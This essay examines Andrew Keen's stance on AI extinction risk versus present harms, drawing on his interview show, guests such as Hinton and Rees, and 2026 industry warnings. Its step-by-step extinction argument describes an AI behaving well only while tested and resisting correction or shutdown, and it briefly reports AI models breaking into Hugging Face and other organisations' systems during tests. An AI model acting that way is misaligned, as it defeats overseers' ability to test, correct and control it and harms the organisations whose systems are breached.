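# Andrew Keen on AI: extinction risk and present harms

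## Who is Andrew Keen, and what are the two sides he stands between?

Andrew Keen is a British-American writer and broadcaster, born in north London around 1960, who made his name as a critic of the internet industry. He studied history at the University of London and political science at Berkeley, then taught at universities in Massachusetts. In 1995 he founded Audiocafe.com, a start-up backed by Intel and SAP that closed in April 2000. He lives in San Francisco. Since 2010 he has hosted an interview show, now called Keen On America, which has come to cover AI regularly.

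Some people who worry about AI fear existential risk, the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects. Others think attention should go instead to present harms, meaning the damage AI and its owners already do or will soon do, such as lost jobs, concentrated wealth, misuse and loneliness. Keen discusses both kinds of worry on his show, but his own position takes some work to identify because his job is to ask questions.

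### Four books about the internet

Keen's first book, *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007), attacked Web 2.0, meaning blogs, YouTube, Wikipedia and other sites that ran on material their users supplied for free. He wrote that "what is free is actually costing us a fortune," arguing that free amateur content drains advertising and sales from newspapers, record labels and publishers, and so eliminates the editors and experts who kept standards up.

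In *Digital Vertigo* (2012), Keen argued that social networks such as Facebook and Twitter trap people into living in public and deprive them of privacy and solitude. He compared the result to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time.

By the time of *The Internet Is Not the Answer* (2015), Keen's complaint had become largely economic. He described the internet as a vicious circle that harms its users more as it develops. He argued that it had produced monopolists such as Apple and Amazon that hinder competition and fairness between rich and poor, and that it encouraged intolerance and narcissism.

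*How to Fix the Future* (2018) is Keen's constructive book. He compares the digital revolution to the industrial revolution, which also upended lives and trades until societies learned to deal with it. He proposes five remedies: regulation, competitive innovation, social responsibility, education, and the choices of workers and consumers.

In all four books, the damage comes from companies and the habits of their users, and none of the arguments depends on a machine acting against its makers. A reader who knew only the books would reasonably guess that Keen belongs with the people who worry about present harms, though the last book came out four years before ChatGPT.

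Keen's first book had a mixed reception. Michiko Kakutani of the *New York Times* found it shrewd. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, thought the web needed a reality check but complained that Keen was over the top and had drawn a caricature of a position. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly said Keen was just looking for an angle that would sell a book. Whether or not that was fair, Keen was exaggerating for effect long before he talked about AI, and some of his claims about AI are exaggerated in the same way.

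### The show, and Keith Teare

TechCrunch, a Silicon Valley news site, launched an online television channel in June 2010 with six programmes. Tubefilter's *TechCrunchTV Launches, Media Co's Gaga For Web Shows* (2010) lists Keen On among them, as a weekly debate show with a host from outside the staff. Worth reported that Keen later took the show to Techonomy, a New York media and events company. He now publishes it on Substack and the podcast platforms, and he numbers the episode of 7 November 2026 as 3090. His count seems plausible, since Pod Engine's *Keen On* page, part of a podcast index, lists 2,296 episodes between April 2022 and October 2026, or well over one a day.

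Most of Keen's interviews have nothing to do with AI. In one week of late April 2026, he published interviews about slavery in a Virginia county, the Iran war and the history of liberalism. He discusses technology mostly in a weekly slot called That Was The Week, named after the newsletter of the man he argues with there.

That man is Keith Teare, a British-American entrepreneur and investor. He co-founded TechCrunch, once ran a company called RealNames, and now heads SignalRank. His incubator, Archimedes Labs, has backed many start-ups. Teare is a convinced optimist about AI, and the title of one of his episodes from spring 2026 ends "AI Is Not Dangerous". A few weeks later he faced Jonathan Rauch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington. In *Can Keith Teare Convince Jonathan Rauch That AI Is Benign?*, Keen reports that Teare told Rauch that a language model is a statistical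 engine for producing words, no cleverer than a calculator, and that any danger lies in what people do with it. Teare is less optimistic about employment and accepts that many jobs will go.

Keen spends an hour a week contradicting Teare, so his remarks in those conversations will sound gloomier than they might in other company. Both men also have ties to the industry. Teare invests in start-ups, and Keen is married to Google's vice-president for litigation and discovery, according to his older biographical notes on Keen On America.

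### How AI could end humanity, according to those who fear it

The case for extinction has a few steps, and people who reject it usually reject a particular one.

1. Companies build superintelligence, AI that is far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks.
2. Nobody can verify its goals. Engineers train these systems and don't write their aims down line by line, so they can watch what a system does in tests but can't read off what it will pursue in a situation the tests never covered. A system that recognised a test might also behave well only for as long as the test lasted.
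3. People lose control of it. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and less interference, and a system that somebody has switched off reaches no goals at all. So it has a reason to resist correction, and by step 1 it is better at resisting than people are at correcting.
4. It has no particular reason to keep people alive.

The last step doesn't require malice. In *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us* (2026), the journalist Jonathan Cook puts the blame elsewhere but still thinks it wise to assume that such a system would care about us roughly as much as we care about ants or spiders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the argument's best-known advocate, describes an AI that "does not do what we want, and does not care for us" (quoted in Ferguson, *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, 2023).

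The argument is weakest between its second and third steps, because goals that nobody can verify are not necessarily bad. To accept the third step, a person has to think either that training is likely to produce bad goals, or that even a modest chance of them is too high when everyone's life is at stake. Teare rejects the argument earlier because, in his view, a language model has no goals of its own to verify.

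The argument reached a wide public in 2023. In late May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Lewis (2023), in *The problem with AI apocalypticism*, took the statement as a sign that elites had come to think very little of human beings. But its signatories were hard to dismiss. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, as the lead signatories, followed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the heads of other leading laboratories. People who think AI is likely to cause human extinction are commonly called doomers, a label that is often hostile.

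### Who owns it, and whom it hurts

AI ethics is research and activism focused on present harms and on who holds power over AI. Its argument begins with ownership. A few companies decide what to build, whose work to train it on and whose jobs it will replace, and the people affected have no say. This would be just as true if AI stopped improving tomorrow, so the argument doesn't depend on a forecast.

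The second, more aggressive half of the argument treats the extinction story itself as part of the problem. A company that warns people about its own product is also telling them how powerful the product is. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology "prophets" who present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. In his introduction to *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, an interview with the historian, Hedges (2026) says the greatest danger comes from the capitalists behind the technology, and he names Altman and Elon Musk.

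These critics don't all want the same thing. Cook thinks the problem is the super-rich, who were already wrecking the planet before they had AI to help them. The software engineer Ian Duncan, in *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), is afraid of cheap AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure, and of a few companies using public fear to shut everyone else out of the technology. He wants to make AI more widely available, which many people who worry about misuse would hate.

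### What they fight over

Much of the quarrel is about attention. In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, Robbins (2026) complains that elites are obsessed with the end of the world while most people have bigger problems, and begins with King Æthelred, who responded to a Viking army in 1009 with three days of national prayer. Attention has also shifted over time. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described 2023, when more than 30,000 people signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development, as a period that had passed. By autumn 2026 the fear had returned, and Duncan received a text message from his father-in-law, a doctor at an American public hospital, about how scared everyone there was.

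Duncan uses the heading "The meteor eats the budget" for the complaint that attention to a spectacular hypothetical disaster draws resources away from dull and likely ones. The other side replies that a small chance of human extinction can still justify a large budget, and that nobody could fix the problem afterwards.

The hardest dispute is over what to regulate. People who fear extinction want limits on the most powerful models before anyone builds or releases them, while people who care about present harms want rules for what companies do with the models they already sell. The first group sees a strict licence for powerful models as a bare minimum. To the second, it can look like regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage, because only a very rich company can afford the licence. The technologists Harper Reed and John Borthwick discussed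 this danger on Hidden Forces' *Will AI Really Kill Us All?* (2026).

Still, a person can consistently believe both that AI might kill everyone and that it is already making some people poorer and lonelier, since neither claim makes the other less likely. The 2023 pause letter raised both concerns. In the passage that Skeptic magazine quotes, the signatories ask about propaganda and lost jobs, then about minds that might replace us and loss of control of civilisation, and conclude that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* similarly argues that, whether or not AI causes extinction, its harms could be catastrophic and private companies shouldn't have this much power.

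Some events fit both descriptions. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The break-in was both an ordinary security failure with a real victim and a case of AI doing something its makers had not intended.

It is harder to believe the extinction story while also believing that it is only a sales pitch. But even these beliefs conflict less than they seem to, because people with bad motives sometimes give accurate warnings.

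### How to read what Keen says

A search found no essay, talk or book chapter in which Keen sets out his own position on extinction risk from AI. The available material is mostly show notes, the text he publishes with each episode, in which several people's opinions run together.

Keen's first-person introductions are the best evidence of his own opinions. In *An AI Communion of Saints* (2026), about Americans who use ChatGPT to summon spirits, he writes that he has "always suspected" that the most intriguing thing about AI is its metaphysical potential, and ends by calling it a digital replica of traditional faith. The claims in between mostly belong to his guest, the journalist Sam Kestenbaum, and Keen marks them with phrases like "according to Kestenbaum". The lists of takeaways that follow many introductions usually summarise the guest's views. In one Keen On America list, the "he" credited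 with the view that AI marks a return to human agency is not Keen.

It is sometimes unclear whether Keen's notes express his own opinions or Teare's. In July 2026, Keen wrote in *Kill Bill or Kill Keith?* that AI companies were "cynically" backing a bill in Congress to require a kill switch. The remark appears in the middle of a summary of Teare's opinions but isn't attributed to him. Keen published it under his own name, which is some evidence that he agreed with it, though weaker evidence than a first-person statement. The older notes are harder to interpret because many are a single line in the third person, such as the one in which Keen and Teare discuss how AI is "now unstoppable". Either man may have believed that, or neither. Keen's early opinions are therefore harder to determine than his recent ones, and an apparent change between 2023 and 2026 may partly reflect a change in how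 he writes his notes.

Keen likes to ask provocative questions, but an interviewer who asks whether AI will kill us all is not claiming that it will. He also likes jokes. His list of Rauch's fears ends with an AI that kills everyone, "(even Keith)".

One episode doesn't count because Keen wasn't on it. While he was travelling in Europe in mid-2026, Teare ran the show and interviewed, or sparred with, an AI imitation of Keen's voice and manner. The following week, in *Payback's a Bitch, Baby!*, Keen said he found the fake more interesting than the original.

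## Does Keen think AI could wipe out humanity?

Keen has said neither that AI will wipe out humanity nor that it can't. He mostly doubts that anyone knows, and by May 2026 he was mocking people who talk as though they do. He has also interviewed several people who take the danger seriously, most notably Geoffrey Hinton.

### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the pause letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose the pause. They did not object to most AI research or to the models already on sale, so the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy is too broad in describing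 the letter as a demand for a pause on AI development.

Keen discussed a pause with Teare in episode 1405. Apart from biographies, the episode's notes on Keen On America are one sentence, in which "Andrew talks to Keith about the absurdity" of trying to pause generative AI, and about why "we should be optimistic" about a future without work. The sentence doesn't mention the letter, but the two men were almost certainly discussing it.

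It is unclear whether "absurdity" is Keen's own word. The sentence presents the absurdity as a given, and it was published under his show's name, so he presumably didn't mind it much. But the workless future in the second half of the sentence is Teare's idea, and when Teare described it again in May 2026, Keen told him he didn't want to live there. Keen may have changed his mind in three years, but more likely the sentence summarised Teare all along. The word should therefore be attributed to the conversation, and it would be unfair to quote it as Keen's verdict.

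Even if Keen did mean it, he could have called a pause absurd and still taken the danger seriously. People who are terrified of AI often point out that a laboratory that stops training loses ground to any rival that continues in secret. Teare's reason would be different, since he thinks there is nothing to fear. The other early note on Keen On America, the "now unstoppable" one, fits the practical objection better than it fits Teare's. At most, the early notes are evidence of what Keen thought about a policy, and they contain nothing about the odds of extinction.

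### Guests who warn, and one who scoffs

Extinction was already a subject on the show. Lit Hub's *Climate, Pandemic, Artificial Intelligence, and Nukes* announces Keen's interview with Michael Bess, a Vanderbilt University historian who counts AI among humanity's four greatest challenges. In episode 1515, Keen talked to the novelist Jordan Crandall about an "imminent age of superintelligence", but the worry in the episode notes on Keen On America is that people won't be able to tell man from machine, not that they will die.

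Kristian Rönn, a Swedish entrepreneur who once worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave Keen a fuller version of the warning when he came on to discuss his book *The Darwinian Trap*. He argues that evolution has left people and institutions in the habit of taking the immediate advantage, even when everyone loses in the long run. Countries build dangerous weapons because their rivals might, and they will develop AI recklessly for the same reason. Rönn fears AI partly because it could help people make worse weapons and engineer pandemics. He proposes controlling the supply of AI chips, much as treaties restrict nuclear materials. That could work only while advanced chips remain hard to make.

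In his introduction on Keen On America, Keen doesn't dispute any of Rönn's diagnosis, but he has doubts about the solution. He refers to the "obvious challenges" of "UN style" regulation, then says Rönn remains hopeful anyway. This resembles the practical objection to a pause, and here the wording is easier to attribute to Keen.

Keen was just as polite to the science journalist Adam Becker, author of *More Everything Forever*, who thinks the fear is nonsense. Becker told him that the case for existential risk mistakenly treats intelligence as one measurable quantity, which a machine could have more of. That's a fair complaint about loose talk of machines a thousand times cleverer than people, but the extinction argument requires only an AI that is better than people at the skills that matter in a conflict, such as planning, persuading and breaking into computers. In his introduction on Keen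 On America, Keen jokes about Becker's title but doesn't object to his argument. He introduces Rönn and Becker with about equal sympathy, so neither introduction reveals much about what he believes.

### Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20%

The Hinton interview, from mid-August 2025, is more useful because Keen comments on the central claim. Hinton did much of the research behind modern AI at the University of Toronto and joined Google in 2013. He later won a Turing Award and, in 2024, the Nobel Prize in physics. He left Google in 2023 and began a campaign to warn governments, companies and the public, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025).

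In *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, Keen asks Hinton, "So will AI wipe us out?" Hinton put the chance at about 10 to 20%, but told Keen that "the number means nobody's got a clue what's going to happen". He would commit only to a chance of more than 1% and less than 99%.

Hinton separates two kinds of danger. In the near term, he fears that bad people will use AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, virus design and cyberattacks that could bring down major banks. He also expects mass unemployment. The existential threat doesn't depend on human malice. An AI cleverer than people may stop needing them, and people have never shared the planet with anything like that. Hinton says we should be as worried as if we had seen an alien invasion fleet through a telescope. He expects superintelligence within five to twenty years.

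He doesn't exactly regret his part in this. Without him, he thinks, generative AI would have arrived perhaps a week later.

He proposes building what he calls AI mothers. He doesn't expect people to keep a more intelligent system submissive, so he wants engineers to give it strong maternal instincts towards humanity. A mother and her baby are the only example he knows of in which the more powerful being looks after the weaker one. If this worked, a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people alive even after they had lost control of it. But engineers would have to instil the instinct and then check that it was there, and nobody can yet verify the goals of such a system. People would also have to accept being in the baby's position. Keen calls the proposal "radical" and doesn't say whether he believes in it.

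### Does Hinton know no more than "you or I"?

Keen calls the estimate Hinton's way of saying "he has no more idea than you or I" about whether AI will kill everyone. This is a joke at an expert's expense, but it is also the closest Keen's early remarks on extinction come to an argument.

It is partly right. There are no past cases from which to calculate the risk, as Hinton admits, and skill at building neural networks doesn't make a person good at forecasting their effects on the world. In a 2022 tournament, before ChatGPT, AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, estimated the risk. According to a passage from the results that a reader posted on the website of the podcast The Studies Show, the median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%. The two groups' estimates barely converged after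 they saw each other's arguments. The typical superforecaster's estimate was below the 1% that Hinton treats as a minimum, so he can't claim that this minimum is generally accepted.

Keen's comment is misleading, though, because it drops the floor altogether. "Between 1% and 99%" sounds like a shrug, but the lower figure matters a great deal when the loss is this large. About eight billion people are alive. A 1% chance that all of them die is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths:

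0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

The average is only a way of comparing risks, since AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. Spread over the rest of this century, 80 million deaths come to about 1.1 million a year, roughly the number of people who die on the world's roads. Governments spend a lot of money on road safety, and people don't consider that an overreaction. At Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%, the average total is between 800 million and 1.6 billion deaths. Even at the superforecasters' 0.38%, it is about 30 million. These totals exclude the people who would never be born.

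This kind of calculation can be abused, because eight billion multiplied by any made-up percentage looks alarming. Anyone who uses it should therefore give a reason to think the percentage isn't practically zero. Hinton's reason is that people are building something that may become more capable than they are, and nobody knows how to control it. Readers may find that unconvincing, but it gives the estimate some basis. The calculation shows only that a small chance of extinction justifies some effort to prevent it, not that a pause, chip controls or AI mothers would help.

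*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the best case that real ignorance about the problem justifies ignoring it. It argues that forecasts more than about five years ahead are so unreliable that they are almost useless for policy, and that any estimate of extinction risk should start from zero because humans have never gone extinct. The essay concedes that the past is a limited guide. It is an even weaker guide here, because every surviving species has a perfect record of not having died out. Zero may be a sensible starting point, but someone who says that nothing can be known about the next fifty years has no grounds for staying there, because calling the risk negligible is also a long-range forecast.

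Confident predictions of doom have the same problem as confident dismissals of it. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, told a reporter that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity, according to Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025). The book's title is conditional, so Soares can be nearly sure of it and still hope that nobody builds such an AI. But being nearly certain what an unbuilt machine would do takes much more knowledge than Hinton thinks anyone has.

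Keen keeps to the subject despite Hinton's ignorance. His next sentence begins "That said" and goes on to Hinton's other fears. But the day after the Hinton interview, he had a guest plainly more to his taste.

### The wrong apocalypse

Martin Rees, the British astronomer, co-founded Cambridge University's centre for the study of existential risk and in 2003 published a book about the end of civilisation. He told Keen that he was "very skeptical" about an AI takeover. Rees worries more about engineered diseases, which a small laboratory could produce without anyone noticing, and about the networks that run electricity grids and the internet. He thinks society could collapse within two or three days if those networks failed.

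Keen found it "striking" that someone with Rees's background disagreed with Hinton and the doomers. In his introduction on Keen On America, he called Rees "prescient", a word Keen's own biographical notes use for his books, and ended with Rees's view that "we are preparing for the wrong apocalypse". He had described Hinton as the "so-called" Godfather of AI. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that Keen found Rees easier to believe than Hinton.

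Rees thinks a catastrophe in the next ten or twenty years is perhaps more likely than ever. He and Hinton agree on a good deal, since Hinton's list of near-term dangers includes new viruses and cyberattacks. They disagree about whether AI itself could become humanity's enemy, and on that point Keen seems to lean towards Rees.

A month later, introducing the security expert Bruce Schneier in September 2025, Keen gave a reason of his own, writing that AI might turn out to be "reassuringly less revolutionary than both its critics and supporters promise". If he's right, the extinction argument fails at an early step, because AI won't become superintelligent. AI has improved a great deal since then, so his guess looks worse now.

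In the same week, on Keen On America, he counted himself among the "traditional tech naysayers". Teare had called the $3 trillion boom in AI investment "predestined", and Keen replied that this sort of argument added up to "about $3 trillion worth of madness". His scepticism about Silicon Valley makes him less inclined to fear AI, because he doesn't trust the industry's account of how powerful its products will be.

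### "Ridiculous hysteria"

Keen made his harshest remark about the fear of extinction on 10 May 2026, a few weeks after Teare's "AI Is Not Dangerous" episode. Teare had written an editorial about a future in which nobody has to work, basic goods are plentiful and government is barely visible. In the notes to Keen On America's *That Sounds Incredibly Boring* (2026), Keen rejects this future in the first person and also criticizes the pessimists. He complains of "all the ridiculous hysteria about AI", which he calls "just one chapter in our history", and writes that the promise of mass abundance is "as somnolent as the fear it will wipe out our civilization". He then adds "Pass the Soma", a reference to the drug that keeps everyone docile in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

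Keen calls both stories "somnolent," presumably because they make their audience passive. If paradise or death is coming regardless, there's nothing left for anyone to decide. That's a reasonable complaint about how people talk about AI, but it has no bearing on whether either story is true.

The remark draws on the view of history held by Patrick Wyman, a podcaster who had been on the show a few days earlier to talk about *Lost Worlds*. Wyman argues that history is mostly unintentional and unexpected, and that there are many civilisations rather than one, full of failures and side effects, and none was inevitable. Keen concludes that people are always in the middle of history, and that anyone who announces its end or a new beginning is deluded.

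Teare answered that civilisation is singular. He sees its progress as a long climb, broadly linear for two hundred years, and thinks a small number of people at the top of a pyramid do most of the work of advancing it. He is confident in technology's potential but much less confident in human decisions, and he told Keen that we had reached a fork in the road. Keen suspected that we were in "a nonlinear moment masquerading as progress". According to the notes, Wyman and Teare are both right "at different scales".

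Wyman's view is a good corrective to Teare's, since two hundred years is a short period to extrapolate from. It is a much weaker answer to the doomers. Everyone who has looked back at history has done so from the middle of it, because nobody would be left to look back after it ended. The survival of people elsewhere was also little comfort to those whose civilisation was lost. And if history is full of surprises, an unprecedented catastrophe could be one of them.

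Keen also cited Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who warned in the 1970s that there would soon be too many people for the planet to support. Ehrlich was wrong, and Keen drew the lesson that most people, doomers and optimists alike, are probably wrong about AI. But one failed prediction of doom is little evidence that the next will fail. And if most people are probably wrong about AI, everyone has reason to doubt their own view, including those who find the idea that AI could wipe out humanity ridiculous.

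He seems to have half accepted this in the same conversation. When the two men discussed research showing that press coverage of AI is overwhelmingly negative, Keen attributed the negativity to "genuine uncertainty" rather than blaming the press. It's hard to see why people who are genuinely uncertain about their survival would be ridiculous for worrying about it, so his real target may be how sure they sound. That reading fits what he wrote about Hinton nine months earlier, and his decision later in May to bring on Rauch to put the case for worry to Teare.

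## Does he believe Silicon Valley's own warnings?

Some of the people who warn most loudly about AI also sell it. The heads of leading laboratories signed the 2023 extinction statement and then went on building. Keen has distrusted Silicon Valley for two decades, so he might be expected to dismiss their warnings as advertising. But someone who calls the warnings advertising could mean any of these things:

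- AI companies profit from talk of doom.
- They exaggerate the danger because it pays.
- The danger is therefore unreal.

The first claim on this list does not imply the last, though it is easy to slip from one to the other. A man who sells burglar alarms profits from the fear of burglars and may exaggerate how many there are, but burglars still exist. Teare believes that the companies profit from the fear of AI, that they exaggerate the danger, and, for a separate reason, that AI is harmless. Keen plainly believes that they profit and sometimes comes close to saying that they exaggerate. He has not said that the danger is unreal, and he openly doubted Teare's claim that it is.

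### The "Panic Campaign"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, makes a slightly different accusation. According to Keen, she says that doomers such as Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, are driving a campaign to make an AI apocalypse look inevitable. Keen's notes are undated, but the episode must be later than May 2024, when Sutskever left OpenAI. Teare took the accusation seriously enough to devote his newsletter to it. Keen wrote "I'm not so sure", and remarked that Silicon Valley has a weakness for conspiracy theories, particularly ones against itself. Then Weiss-Blatt joined the two men on the show, and Keen admitted that her analysis "isn't entirely absurd".

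She complains more about organisation than about profit. The two overlap in Sutskever's case, because he left OpenAI to start the company Safe Superintelligence, but many doomers have nothing to sell except books. She evidently thinks the alarm is overblown, though Keen doesn't report her as saying that AI is harmless.

If she is right, people should give less weight to the amount of alarm, because twenty worried articles prompted by the same few campaigners are weaker evidence than they look. But the campaign doesn't make the argument about machines whose goals nobody can verify any better or worse. Keen's grudging half-agreement seems about right.

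### Dario Amodei, from guilty teenager to salesman

On this question, Keen and Teare argue about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, more than any other company. Its founders left OpenAI because they thought it paid too little attention to safety. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", in which he described the existential dangers of AI but rejected doomsday pessimism.

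Teare compared Amodei to a teenager with religious parents who believes in waiting for marriage but wants to have sex now and feels guilty about it. "Teare is right," Keen wrote, adding that Amodei "certainly wants to have his cake and eat it too". Keen thought the same of Altman and Musk. He gave up on Musk altogether but hoped that Amodei might grow into "a responsibly accountable adult".

Keen agrees with a charge of hypocrisy, and hypocrites often believe what they preach. The teenager in the joke really does feel guilty, so Teare's comparison, which Keen endorsed, implies that Amodei means his warnings and builds the technology anyway. Amodei's defenders would say that somebody is going to build it, and that careful people had better be among the first. That argument is coherent but very convenient, because every laboratory can say the same about its rivals. Kristian Rönn described this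 trap to Keen, in which everyone does the reckless thing because the others might.

Teare was even kinder to Amodei in March 2026. According to the notes on Keen On America, he made the "best point of the week" when he said that nobody was setting AI policy, fear was filling the gap, and Amodei was at least trying to lead. Another episode of That Was The Week from about that time is titled "Why Dario Amodei Might Be the 21st Century's First Real Leader".

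In episode 2877 of Keen On, *Let's Just Say It Out Loud* (18 April), Teare says Amodei's talk of mass death and mass unemployment is a sales pitch for Anthropic. As Teare describes it, the pitch is that AI is too dangerous for anyone else to control, so the government should back Anthropic and leave it alone. Teare also blames a media frenzy, which he thinks the chief executives feed by giving the story of doom too much airtime. He faults the American public too, saying its justified gloom about the economy makes it receptive to bad news. He cites Stanford's AI Index, according to which Americans trust AI less than people in any other country.

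Teare then makes the much larger claim that AI is not dangerous at all, even potentially or in the wrong hands. This doesn't follow from anything he says about Amodei, but he doesn't rely on those remarks to support it. According to Keen, Teare told Jonathan Rauch a few weeks later that it is a mistake even to suppose there is such a thing as "the AI in itself". If he's right, there is nothing that could turn against anyone, whatever Amodei's motives are.

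But he has trouble sticking to the claim. He told Rauch that any danger lies in what people do with AI, which means it can be dangerous in the wrong hands. In episode 2877, he praises Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for acknowledging the risks and explaining what he is doing about them. On Teare's view, Hassabis deserves no credit for that, because the problem he is working on doesn't exist.

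Keen didn't accept Keith Teare's claim that AI is not dangerous, writing in the introduction, "I'm certainly not so sure." He also kept his distance from the account of Amodei's business strategy, attributing it to Teare and adding "in Keith's reading at least". He made fun of Teare's certainty, telling listeners to repeat that AI is not dangerous as if they were in "a Silicon Valley seminary", to sing it like a Methodist choir, and to take their "ideological medicine".

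### The "Kill Bill"

Keen is harsher about the companies in his July 2026 notes on the bill to require a kill switch, some way of shutting an AI system down. He names Anthropic and OpenAI among the bill's backers and accuses them of regulatory capture, saying they want to set their market dominance "in stone".

Keen appears to be paraphrasing an accusation of Teare's, though this time he didn't add a qualifier like "in Keith's reading at least". The pun on *Kill Bill* sounds like Keen's own. Teare thinks most of AI's "enemies" are good people, such as authors and workers whom the technology has caught unprepared. The companies are his example of enemies with worse intentions.

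The charge has a plausible mechanism. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. A strict kill-switch rule could therefore cripple the developers of downloadable models while burdening Anthropic and OpenAI fairly little. However, people who fear extinction would want the rule for the same reason, because a model that nobody can switch off is what they fear. So showing that the big companies would benefit from the rule doesn't show that it is a bad one.

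Their opponents also had financial interests. In the same week Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, published an open letter in favour of open-source AI. Nvidia sells chips to people who train models, so he presumably wants many people to train them. Teare suspected that the plan would backfire, because Chinese laboratories that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's chips had learned to train models cheaply on the outputs of American ones. Both sides had a financial interest, so Congress couldn't use that alone to decide between them.

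### "Gambling with our lives"

The warnings of September 2026 are harder to explain as marketing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had recently published a blog post called "An Alien Mind" about AI that improves itself and how badly prepared the world is for the consequences. In the second week of the month, a young researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also said that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private.

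The post had 159 million views by 10 September, according to Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

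Lichtenberg pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) that none of this was new. Hubinger had said similar things for years, including in a 2022 talk. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks people listened this time because the public had turned against AI and because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems.

Coxon anticipated the suspicion and wrote "This is not a marketing stunt", a line that PBS News Hour quoted on air, but some people still suspected it was one. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, sees their suspicion as a sign of deep distrust of the industry, and notes that many people find power exciting even when it is destructive. In *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us* (2026), the media critic Jeff Jarvis describes doomers as people who say their own technology could doom humankind and that they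 should therefore have "unfettered control over it".

That is a fair description of the pitch Teare attributes to Amodei, but a poor one of doomers in general. Jarvis calls Yudkowsky their primary prophet, and Yudkowsky says he wants all AI development to stop until people are ready. The description also doesn't fit September's warnings very well. A sales pitch has to end with a reason to trust the seller. Coxon ended by telling people not to trust either of his former employers, and Hubinger ended by saying that his own employer didn't know how to solve the problem.

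The warnings have also backfired, if they were meant to win the government's support without its control. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told OpenAI and Anthropic that they now needed government approval. Keen quotes Teare's complaint that the companies had "invited the government into the room" and that it was behaving as if it owned the door. In early September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The warnings may still have been a strategy, but these results make it harder to believe that the companies keep issuing them purely for the money.

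Even if the companies' warnings are self-interested, it doesn't follow that people should believe the opposite. Someone might think, before hearing from any company, that the chance of catastrophe is 5%. If the companies would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, this person learns nothing from them and should stay at 5% rather than drop to zero. If the companies are one and a half times as likely to warn when the danger is real, the odds rise from 5:95 to 7.5:95, which is a chance of about 7%. These numbers are only an illustration, but a self-interested warning is normally little or no evidence of danger, and it isn't evidence of safety.

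The companies' warnings would count as evidence against the danger only if companies were more likely to warn when there was nothing to fear. One decent argument for this is that people who really thought their product might kill everyone would stop making it. Coxon did stop, and someone who keeps going may sincerely believe, even if wrongly, that stopping alone would only change who wins the race.

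Self-interested people are sometimes right. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, eventually supported phasing them out. It stood to make money from the replacements, but the ozone layer really was thinning.

It's also possible to believe Coxon entirely and still not be very frightened. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defends Coxon against people who were lying about his career, and thinks he is well placed to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. Whether those beliefs are true is a separate question, and Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. Newton also observes that Anthropic's sense of doom attracts talent, so people who already feared AI may be overrepresented there. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence that the danger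 is real, even if they are all sincere.

### Flying saucers and a Methodist choir

A search for Keen's episodes from September to early December 2026 found none in which he responds to Coxon or Hubinger. He and Teare talk about technology every week, so they very likely discussed the resignation somewhere, but it would be wrong to guess what he said.

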